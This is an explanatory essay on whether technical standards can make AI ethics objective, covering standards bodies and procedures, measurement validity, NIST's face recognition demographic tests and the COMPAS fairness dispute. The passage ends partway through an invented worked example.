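# Standardising AI ethics: can technical standards supply objective criteria?

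## What AI standards are, who writes them, and what "objective" means

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, methods or guidance for repeated use. A recognised organisation, called a standards body, develops it, approves it by a set procedure and publishes it. Most standards concern ordinary objects. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), Winfield reported that the catalogue of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) held 22,482 documents, including separate ones for manual toothbrushes, electric toothbrushes and toothpaste. Over the past decade, standards bodies have also taken up artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that work covers fairness, transparency, privacy and other matters usually discussed as ethics.

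Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, counted ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI in an informal survey in December 2017, seven of them from that year. They overlapped heavily on the principles that AI should do no harm, be free of bias, respect dignity and privacy, and leave humans accountable. An engineer could agree with all of them and still not know what to build, and an inspector would not know what to check. Advocates of AI standards hope to close this gap with objective criteria. An objective criterion is a stated test that leads different competent assessors to the same verdict when they apply it to the same evidence.

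### Requirements and recommendations

ISO shares its drafting rules with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. The rules define a requirement as an expression that conveys "objectively verifiable criteria", from which nobody may deviate while claiming to conform (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An auditor can enforce only the "shall" statements, since a company that ignores every "should" still conforms. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it isn't, to consider leaving it out.

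The rules also bar requirements that nobody can verify. A drafter may not write that a part shall be "sufficiently strong", because that is subjective, or specify a lifetime that no known test can confirm in a reasonably short time. By the same reasoning, an ISO standard could not include "sufficiently fair" as a requirement, so drafters would have to replace it with a test or drop it.

Wherever possible, drafters must specify how a product should perform and leave the design open. The rules give the example of a table, which should be required to show a given stability and strength under test rather than to have four wooden legs. Drafters should also usually choose tests on the finished product over requirements about the manufacturing process, with exceptions for products like pressure vessels, where an inspector may need to see how the maker works. AI ethics standards, however, usually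 set requirements for the process.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though governments sometimes write binding standards of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the US federal standard for child car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies even the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). The standard can be this precise because the relevant measures and tests are well understood and nobody disputes that injury to a child is a harm.

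### How a draft becomes a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany. The two organisations have run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, since 1987. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes the general AI standards. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study drawing on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, puts SC 42's membership at 45 participating and 25 observing countries.

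Experts whom the national bodies nominate write the draft in a working group. The committee then looks for consensus, which does not mean unanimity. Under the 2026 procedural rules of ISO/IEC, when an important part of the interests concerned keeps objecting, the committee's leadership has to hear the objection and try in good faith to resolve it. The objectors have no veto, and the leadership alone judges whether consensus exists. (ISO (2026) announced a single edition of these rules for both organisations, for publication in July 2026.)

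All national bodies then vote on the draft over twelve weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, a final draft normally goes to a second, six-week vote under the same rules. Abstentions do not count. If the 45 participating members of SC 42 were the only voters and none abstained, twelve votes against would stop a draft.

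Negative votes do not count either, unless technical comments accompany them. This is a sensible guard against obstruction of a toothbrush standard, but it means that a country with a moral objection to a fairness standard has to restate it as a technical one.

Committees can also publish weaker documents. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development and may contain requirements. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements or recommendations, and a simple majority is enough to publish it. Readers can easily miss this difference when documents are described as "ISO standards for AI ethics". *Normes techniques et éthique de l'IA*, a 2023 French survey of the field by Gornet and Maxwell, lists ISO/IEC documents on bias, on trustworthiness, and on ethical and societal concerns. All three are Technical Reports, so they contain no requirements to conform to.

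### The other bodies

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation), writes the European AI standards. The voting members of both organisations are again national bodies. A harmonised standard is one that they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Many European standards originate in international ones. Gornet and Maxwell report that about 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's come from IEC.

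People and companies enter this system through a national body. Anyone may apply to join and, after paying a membership fee, can help draft standards and vote on the national position. Many of the experts come from industry. International associations can obtain liaison status, which lets them comment and send experts to working groups but not vote.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, so individual engineers and academics, rather than countries, fill the working groups and vote in most of its AI ethics projects. It launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016. More than 1,000 volunteers contributed to the initiative's first discussion document, and by 2019 it had 14 working groups drafting standards numbered from 7000 upwards.

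The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that tests commercial systems and publishes frameworks, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It invites public comment on these frameworks but issues them under its own authority, without a vote of members. Gornet and Maxwell think the measures NIST selects for face recognition are likely to become the reference for the whole field.

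### Who checks, and what a certificate means

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The maker or an outsider can do it. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that the maker has met the requirements. ISO does not issue certificates; separate certification bodies do. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines a certifier and formally recognises that it works according to international standards. A certifier can operate without accreditation.

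People tend to think a mark certifies more than it does. Manufacturers put the CE mark on toys, machines and electrical goods sold in Europe, often after assessing the product themselves, though for some categories they must involve an outside organisation designated by an EU country. The mark does not mean that the EU has approved the product. Gornet and Maxwell expect buyers to misread "ethical" certificates in the same way, as guarantees of ethics, when the certifier has confirmed only that a company carried out an impact study or satisfied a formula. They also describe private labels for ethical AI. The criteria for these labels are often not public, and when they aren't, outsiders cannot tell what the label certifies.

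Several experts told Roberts and Ziosi that large language models change constantly, so a certificate for one may soon lose its value. Some thought it might be better to certify the organisation. That certificate would be easier to keep current, but it would give buyers information about the company rather than the model.

### Two senses of "objective"

When people call a criterion objective, they may mean that assessors agree on the result or that the criterion captures the value it stands for. Social scientists call the first property reliability and the second validity. A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated or when made by someone else, and valid to the degree that it captures what it is meant to measure.

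Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this apparatus to the debate on fair algorithms. Their simplest case is height. Each reading with a ruler is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on h. If they don't, taking more readings won't correct the mean. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so the average reported height is too high for both sexes, and more so for men. Roughly, reliability corresponds to errors with a small spread, and validity to errors that average out to zero.

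Fairness, need and risk are harder to measure than height because nobody can observe them directly. They have to be inferred from something else, which may be a poor proxy. US hospitals have used models to pick patients for extra care, and many of these models treated the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Cost can be measured consistently, since two auditors adding up the same bills will reach the same total. But patients with less access to care have lower bills for the same illness, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this. In the model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

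Measures can also be unreliable. A model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teachers do not change that much in a year.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss repeatability over time but set aside agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. Agreement between raters matters more for standards, because much of an audit consists of people reading documents and judging whether they suffice. AI systems add another source of instability, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They propose defining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property within stated limits, rather than as identical outputs. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness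 For Generative AI* (2025) adds two practical criteria, feasibility and usability, to the original pair. Even a valid test is of little use in a standard if no laboratory can afford to run it.

Validity has several parts, and each needs its own evidence. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the list of parts to generative AI, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies much of it to language models that grade other models' output. In the table below, the first six examples come from Jacobs and Wallach and the last from Wallach and colleagues.

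| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole of the value and nothing else? | Care costs reflect access to care as well as need |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents got a low score |
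| Discriminant | Does it track something it should not? | Predicted care costs tracked race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts from outside the measure? | Equal predicted costs did not go with equal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers already know? | Income, as a measure of social status, mostly bears out the link between status and health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes |
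| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Choosing some social groups to protect from demeaning text gives the others lower priority |

Two features of this scheme are hard to reconcile with certification. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, whereas a certificate is either granted or refused. Wallach and colleagues also hold that a measure valid enough in one context may not be valid enough in another, so anyone who uses it in a new context has to examine it again. A standard, however, is meant for repeated use in many contexts.

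### From a value to a pass mark

Wallach and colleagues separate four levels of measurement: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition that names the observable signs, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. A pass-or-fail standard also needs a threshold. Transparency is a good example because it has its own standard, IEEE 7001, drafted by a group that Winfield chaired. A care robot in an elderly woman's home can serve as an illustration.

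The value is that people should be able to find out why the robot acted as it did, but the definition has to specify which people. The IEEE group chose five sets: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. This is already a large value choice. If the group had named only certifiers and investigators, a robot could have counted as transparent even if its owner couldn't understand why it acted as it did.

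The indicators come next. These are the observable facts that serve as evidence. For an investigator, Winfield suggests a data log of what happened before and during an accident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. For the owner, the robot might answer the question "why did you just do that?" and, at a higher level, a question about what it would do if she fell. A log is far easier to check than an explanation, so a committee under pressure to write verifiable requirements will lean towards the log, favouring the investigator's interest over the owner's.

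Someone then has to do the measuring, and the choice of person can affect the result. Suppose the committee decides that testers will stage twenty accidents, give the logs to investigators, and count how many accidents the investigators can explain. The maker's own engineers would probably explain more of them than police officers would. Wallach and colleagues face the same problem when they consider whether linguists, members of the groups concerned, or cheap online workers should label demeaning text.

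The last step is to set the threshold, which here means deciding whether the robot passes with eighteen explained accidents out of twenty or only with twenty. This can't be decided by measurement, because it depends on how bad an unexplained accident is, what better logging would cost, and who bears the loss in each case. Bisconti and Galisai illustrate the general point with miss rates, noting that a rate acceptable in moderating online content would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

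Drafters therefore make value choices at every step, most of all when they set the definition and the threshold. If they go straight from the value to the instrument, they still make these choices, but the choices are harder to see. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both use loose definitions, so the online workers who took part had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

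Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, reach a similar position from philosophy. They distinguish a concept, such as justice, from its many conceptions, such as retributive or procedural justice, and want assessors to justify the conception first, then the metric. Assessors can't avoid this by reporting every metric, because someone still has to decide which result matters when the metrics disagree, as fairness measures often do.

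### Governance standards and measurement standards

Gornet and Maxwell sort existing AI standards into two families. Governance standards set out what an organisation should do, such as consult the people affected, assess risks and assign responsibility. IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns during system design, is one of these. Measurement standards translate a principle into technical terms. Gornet and Maxwell's example is ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias, which gives many mathematical definitions of fairness without identifying a best one. Because it is a Technical Report, it could not have required the use of any of them.

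As of 2023, they found no "norme de performance" in either family, meaning a standard that fixes the results a system has to achieve. This gap is striking because the ISO/IEC drafting rules call for performance requirements wherever possible. Newer documents have not obviously filled it. Roberts and Ziosi describe IEEE 7003, from 2024, as a set of processes and methods for addressing bias, and ISO/IEC TS 12791, from the same year, as a discussion of sources of bias, metrics and treatments. Bisconti and Galisai think the gap is structural, because a standard for AI in general cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. They would leave the numbers to supplementary documents for medicine, transport or banking.

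Standards without thresholds are not necessarily neutral. Winfield argues that every standard is implicitly an ethical one. Safety standards express the principle that products should do no harm, and even the Wi-Fi standard expresses the value of cooperation. This is true, but it doesn't show that standards can work for fairness as they do for safety. Safety standards work because people largely agree on what counts as an injury, and they don't have that agreement about what counts as fair.

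Winfield defines an explicit ethical standard as one that addresses clearly stated ethical concerns and is meant to remove, reduce or at least highlight them. BS 8611, which BSI published in April 2016, was almost certainly the first in robotics. It lists 20 ethical hazards in four categories (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), including deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of employment. For each hazard, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and verify that the measures work. BS 8611 is guidance for designers who want to carry out an ethical risk assessment, and the designers decide how much deception or addiction is too much.

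### The argument for standardising, and the objection to it

The general case for AI standards has five premises. The first is that builders, buyers and regulators need a shared vocabulary. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, suggest that reducing ambiguity between these groups could improve risk management, and ISO/IEC 22989 already defines many of the terms. The second is that standards make evidence comparable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without them, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would have to judge evidence that differed from one provider to the next.

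Comparable evidence should also be cheaper to produce and assess, because laboratories can reuse their tools and assessors already know how the file is organised. The fourth premise is that a maker knows far more about its system than a buyer does, and a certificate lets the maker show what the buyer could not check. Finally, a standard breaks a broad statutory duty, such as the duty to manage risk, into tasks, records and checks that an auditor can work through.

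These premises need different kinds of objectivity. A shared vocabulary, lower costs and auditable records require reliability at most. The premise about buyers also requires validity, because a buyer learns nothing about a value from a certificate for a criterion that doesn't measure it. Comparability falls in between, because two systems can have comparable scores on a criterion that measures the wrong thing.

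The main objection is that ethics depends on context and people disagree about it. Lewis and colleagues point to Confucian and other communitarian traditions, and to the southern African idea of Ubuntu, which gives relationships priority over the individual. They expect such differences to limit any standard that needs consensus on moral outlook. Laws also differ between countries. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system built on the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Gornet and Maxwell argue that a certification mark cannot both apply everywhere and fully fit any one context.

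Defenders can point to medical standards, which the Ada Lovelace Institute says also involve hard value judgements but work because courts, expert witnesses and regulators support them. The four-fifths rule also shows that a legal system can turn a contested idea into a number. Jacobs and Wallach accept that fairness is "essentially contested", with several conflicting meanings, but argue that people can still measure it if they state which meaning they are using. They object to presenting a dispute about values as a mathematical one, because the people whom the system affects are then least able to join in. On that view, a standard can survive the objection if its drafters state their definition openly and someone with the authority to choose the threshold has done so. Each standard has to be checked against those conditions.

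## Face recognition: measuring error differences between groups

Face recognition is a favourable case for objective criteria because people agree on what counts as an error. A tester with identity records can check whether two photographs show the same person, so finding out whether errors are more common for some groups is largely a matter of counting. NIST has published such counts since 2017, and an international standard has governed how testers report them since 2024.

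### Two errors and one threshold

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold its owner has chosen. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall short of it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a match. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fail to produce a match.

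Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Nearly every system applies one threshold to everybody, since it usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to images of two different people when both are from a particular group, that group will have more false matches.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, fault most academic studies for holding the false match rate constant across groups and comparing only false non-matches. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, and it hides the differences in false matches that people would encounter in a real system.

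Which error does more harm depends on the use. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but a false match lets in an intruder. At a stadium that checks visitors against a watchlist, a false match can get a bystander thrown out or detained. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) mentions three wrongful arrests involving police face recognition that came to light in the United States in the summer of 2020. All three people arrested were Black men.

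### NIST's 2019 study

Developers send NIST a finished algorithm, and NIST runs it on photographs it does not share. For the 2019 report, NISTIR 8280, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the rest, the team used country of birth instead and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

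False positives, the general term for wrongly linking two people, varied far more between groups than false negatives. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher among children and the elderly. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

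The pattern had exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Some developers, including Idemia, supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so comparing faces does not inevitably produce large gaps.

These figures also depend on which strangers the tester compares. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as pairing them at random. A vendor that paired people at random could truthfully advertise a rate far below the one NIST would measure for the same product, so an objective criterion has to specify details such as how people are paired.

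### A ratio or a difference

Suppose an algorithm has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B. A million comparisons within each group would produce 100 false matches in A and 1,000 in B. Group B's rate is ten times group A's as a ratio, and 0.09 percentage points higher as an absolute difference, or 900 more false matches per million comparisons. Both descriptions are correct, but a tenfold gap sounds alarming and 0.09 points sounds trivial.

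The industry has preferred the second description. In reply to NIST's headline multiples, the Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that, outside Somalia, nearly all the country-to-country comparisons had false match rates below 1%. The association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* discusses a real case with the same rates as the invented one, 0.1% for Black women, which is ten times the rate for white men. The association stresses that neither rate is above 0.1%.

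That reassurance holds for a single comparison, as when someone unlocks a phone. It fails when a system searches a database, because every entry is another chance of a false match. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the head author of the 2019 study, gives the usual formula. If a database holds N people and the false match rate is FMR, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in it produces at least one false match is:

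1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

If a watchlist holds 500 people, all from the same group as the visitor, then with the invented rates the system would wrongly flag about 5% of visitors from group A and 39% of those from group B. The gap between the groups grows from 0.09 to 34 percentage points without any change to the algorithm. The formula assumes that the system compares the visitor with each entry independently. Some search algorithms instead keep their false alarms roughly constant as the database grows, so testers have to measure those algorithms separately.

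### Summary measures

With two groups, a reader can compare the error rates directly. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the results page for its continuing tests, divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Ranking algorithms therefore requires reducing each algorithm's 50 error rates to one number.

Howard and colleagues tried out two proposals on the error rates of 126 algorithms from the 2019 study. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses differences:

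FDR = 1 − (αA + (1 − α)B)

Here A is the largest difference in false match rates between any two groups, B is the largest difference in false non-match rates, and 1 is a perfect score. The weight α sets how much one kind of error counts relative to the other, which is a value choice. In the invented example, with equal weights and no gap in false non-matches, the score is 0.99955. The tenfold gap in false match rates barely lowers the score because the rates themselves are so small.

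NIST's Inequity Rate divides the highest rate by the lowest for each kind of error, then combines the two ratios as A^α × B^(1−α). It shows the tenfold gap, but it has no upper limit and is undefined if one group has no errors. Howard and colleagues therefore proposed adapting the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1. In their version, the coefficient for two groups is the difference between the rates divided by their sum.

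NIST addressed the problem in a draft report of July 2022, NISTIR 8429. According to *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, NIST found no measure that suited its results perfectly. Its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. (For two groups, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.) Equal rates give a score of 1. Nearly all vendors scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but their scores for false matches ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

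The table applies four measures to three invented systems. System X is the one already described.

| System | False matches per million, A and B | Ratio | Difference per million | Worst rate over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 and 1,000 | 10 | 900 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| Y | 1 and 10 | 10 | 9 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| Z | 10,000 and 11,000 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

System Z has by far the best score on every relative measure, yet members of both groups would be much better off with Y. In *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) give the extreme case of an algorithm that declares every pair of faces a match. Its false match rate is 100% for everybody, so it counts as perfectly fair on relative measures.

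Their remedy is to consider accuracy alongside equality and discard any algorithm that another one beats on both. This left nine algorithms. Among them, Didglobal's had a false non-match rate of 0.22% and an inequality score of 0.54, while Intellifusion's had a rate of 0.38% and a score of 0.37. Choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a more equal spread of errors, which can't be determined from the data. This is a milder problem than the conflicts between fairness measures in criminal justice, where satisfying one definition can rule out another.

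### What the ISO standard requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, turned some of this into requirements for estimating and reporting how a biometric system's performance varies between demographic groups (ISO, 2024). The requirements cover recognition errors, failures to enrol people, shifts in comparison scores and aspects of response time. They also cover threshold settings and how testers establish group membership and state statistical uncertainty.

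NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, adds that the standard requires two summary measures: the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. During drafting, Vemury and Howard reported that the committee had deprecated "aggregate measures", apparently meaning those that combine both kinds of error into one score. If so, the committee did not have to pick a value for α and left readers to weigh false matches against false non-matches themselves.

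ISO's description covers estimating and reporting differences between groups but mentions no acceptable difference. A vendor whose worst group has 300 times the average error rate could apparently conform as fully as one with equal rates, provided that it tested and reported properly. The committee had no established limit to adopt. Grother and colleagues observed in 2019 that nobody had formally specified a tolerable difference for any biometric application. They suggested that a standard limiting such differences might weigh the consequences, which depend strongly on the application. Setting a single limit for phones, airports and police searches would go against that suggestion. The standard is already due for revision, so the question of a limit could come up again.

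### Why measurement worked, and whether vendors improved

NIST could make these comparisons because government agencies had already recorded who was in the photographs. About 0.2% of people in the database for NIST's current search test have photographs with conflicting entries for sex, but such mistakes are rare enough that the identity records can be used to check the algorithms' answers. NIST doesn't release the test photographs, so developers can't train on them. It also runs every submission through the same software interface and has no algorithm of its own to sell. Most values that AI standards address have no comparable records to check results against.

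Even so, results from a search test don't transfer easily to another database. The database in NIST's current test includes 94,115 East Asian women and 10,675 West African women, so an East Asian woman who isn't in it could be confused with many more people than a West African woman could. NIST warns that its false alarm figures are good for comparing algorithms on this database but not for predicting results on others.

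The latest figures still show wide gaps between groups. In one example from the slides, searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. In June 2026, Grother presented one-to-one results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023. At a single threshold, its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

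Some vendors appear to have improved after 2019. NIST states that some developers have addressed the differences, and Biometric Update reported a decrease in bias in 2022. Companies also began to compete on the results, as Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST test* shows. But company announcements need careful reading. In July 2022, Corsight announced equal false match rates for men and women across Black and white test groups, but in the same round of tests, its false match rate for the group it performed worst on was more than 20 times the geometric mean.

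It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to publication, because there is no comparison group of vendors that never saw the results. NIST had been giving developers demographic results since 2017, but Grother and colleagues thought the main incentive in its tests was to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. We can conclude only that public testing let buyers see the gaps and gave some vendors a reason to close them. The gaps persist, and in December 2025 NIST still said that leading algorithms generally distributed errors unevenly.

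### What the numbers leave out

The measurements are highly reliable but less valid as a measure of fairness, as police investigations show. Police have often set their systems to return a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, with no similarity threshold. If the person isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group and the summary measures would show perfect equality. The outcome then depends on the officer who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues did not study this step, but they cite evidence that people often compare faces poorly, and that their performance varies with their own demographic group and that of the person in the photograph.

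The group labels are also crude. Howard and colleagues note that law enforcement officers assigned the race labels in the mugshot data. Country of birth is a rough proxy for ethnicity. NIST's slides list Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and several other peoples under the label "Nigeria". NIST's search test excludes countries with a lot of recent migration between continents, such as Britain, France and the United States, so it has no separate results for Black people born in Britain. NIST did not try to relate errors to skin tone in 2019, partly because estimating skin tone would require another algorithm, which might have its own biases.

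Test photographs also differ from those in the field. The 2019 study used no images from video surveillance or the internet. Critics have called NIST's images too ideal, but NIST replies that large gaps in false matches between groups appear even in good photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm. The choice of images can also change which group has the highest false negative rate. In the 2019 mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates, although differences in the time between photographs may explain this. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their algorithm on their own images, especially since the prototypes that developers submit may not be the products they sell.

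None of these tests addresses whether anyone should use face recognition for a given purpose. Equal error rates would not settle whether a stadium may scan every visitor, and a more accurate system makes unwanted surveillance more effective. Grother describes NIST's benchmarks as measures of performance, not certification, so a good score does not authorise anyone to deploy a system.

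## COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant in the United States is to reoffend. Most defendants fill in a questionnaire when they arrive at jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold people before trial.

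In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, denied this. Both could support their claims with the same records because they measured fairness differently. The argument over face recognition had been about how to compare error rates, but ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which rates a fair tool should equalise. Researchers soon proved that a tool can rarely satisfy both measures.

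### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The records covered a full two years for 7,214 people. ProPublica treated any medium or high score as a "higher risk" rating, and 61% of the people with that rating reoffended.

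COMPAS's errors differed by race. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 805 (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). Mistaken low-risk ratings favoured white defendants, since 48% of white reoffenders had received one, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe responded with a critique in which it compared how often Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended. COMPAS did well on this test. Among those rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica had also published these figures, but gave more weight to COMPAS's errors.

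Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica cites the company's user guide, which says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. ProPublica adds that the racial gap widens when only high scores are counted, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be rated high risk.

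Another of ProPublica's replies was mistaken. The reporters calculated likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders get a higher-risk rating with how often other people do. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that, among defendants with a higher-risk rating, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants, but its own table shows that 59% of the white defendants and 63% of the Black defendants with that rating reoffended. A likelihood ratio measures how far a rating should raise an estimate of someone's risk, and the estimate for Black defendants started higher.

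The exact percentages also call for caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data sets. However, the conflict between the two sides doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because it follows from arithmetic.

### Five measures of fairness

The table applies five common fairness measures to the Broward County records. Each requires some rate to be equal across groups.

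| Measure | Rate that has to be equal | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk rating | 45% | 23% |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | Share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffend | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration | Share of people who reoffend, at each score from 1 to 10 | Roughly the same as for white defendants | Roughly the same as for Black defendants |
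| Demographic parity | Share of everyone in the group with a higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |

The percentages come from ProPublica's counts. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated.

Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a score can satisfy one without the other. Suppose that in both groups, half the people with a score of 5 reoffend and 80% of those with a score of 10 do. The score is calibrated at those two points. If most of the people rated higher-risk in one group have a 10 and most in the other have a 5, that rating will be correct more often in the first group, so predictive parity fails.

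ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended and measured how COMPAS had rated them, whereas Northpointe grouped them by rating and measured how many reoffended. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is the chance that COMPAS will wrongly rate someone like him as high risk. A judge who sees only the score has reason to care about predictive parity, because without it the same rating would mean different things for different defendants.

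Neither side relied on demographic parity. Chouldechova considers it hard to justify for predicting reoffending and better suited to jobs or university admissions, where the law may call for proportional selection. The impact ratio that auditors of hiring tools calculate is a measure of the same type.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting the people in one group. Let *n* be the size of the group and *p* its base rate, the share who reoffend, so that there are *pn* reoffenders. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag, so the tool correctly flags *pn*(1 − FNR) people. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, which makes the number of false positives *pn*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who do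 not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's identity. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows the size of the effect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
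| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (FNR = 0.3) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone the tool flags (PPV = 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
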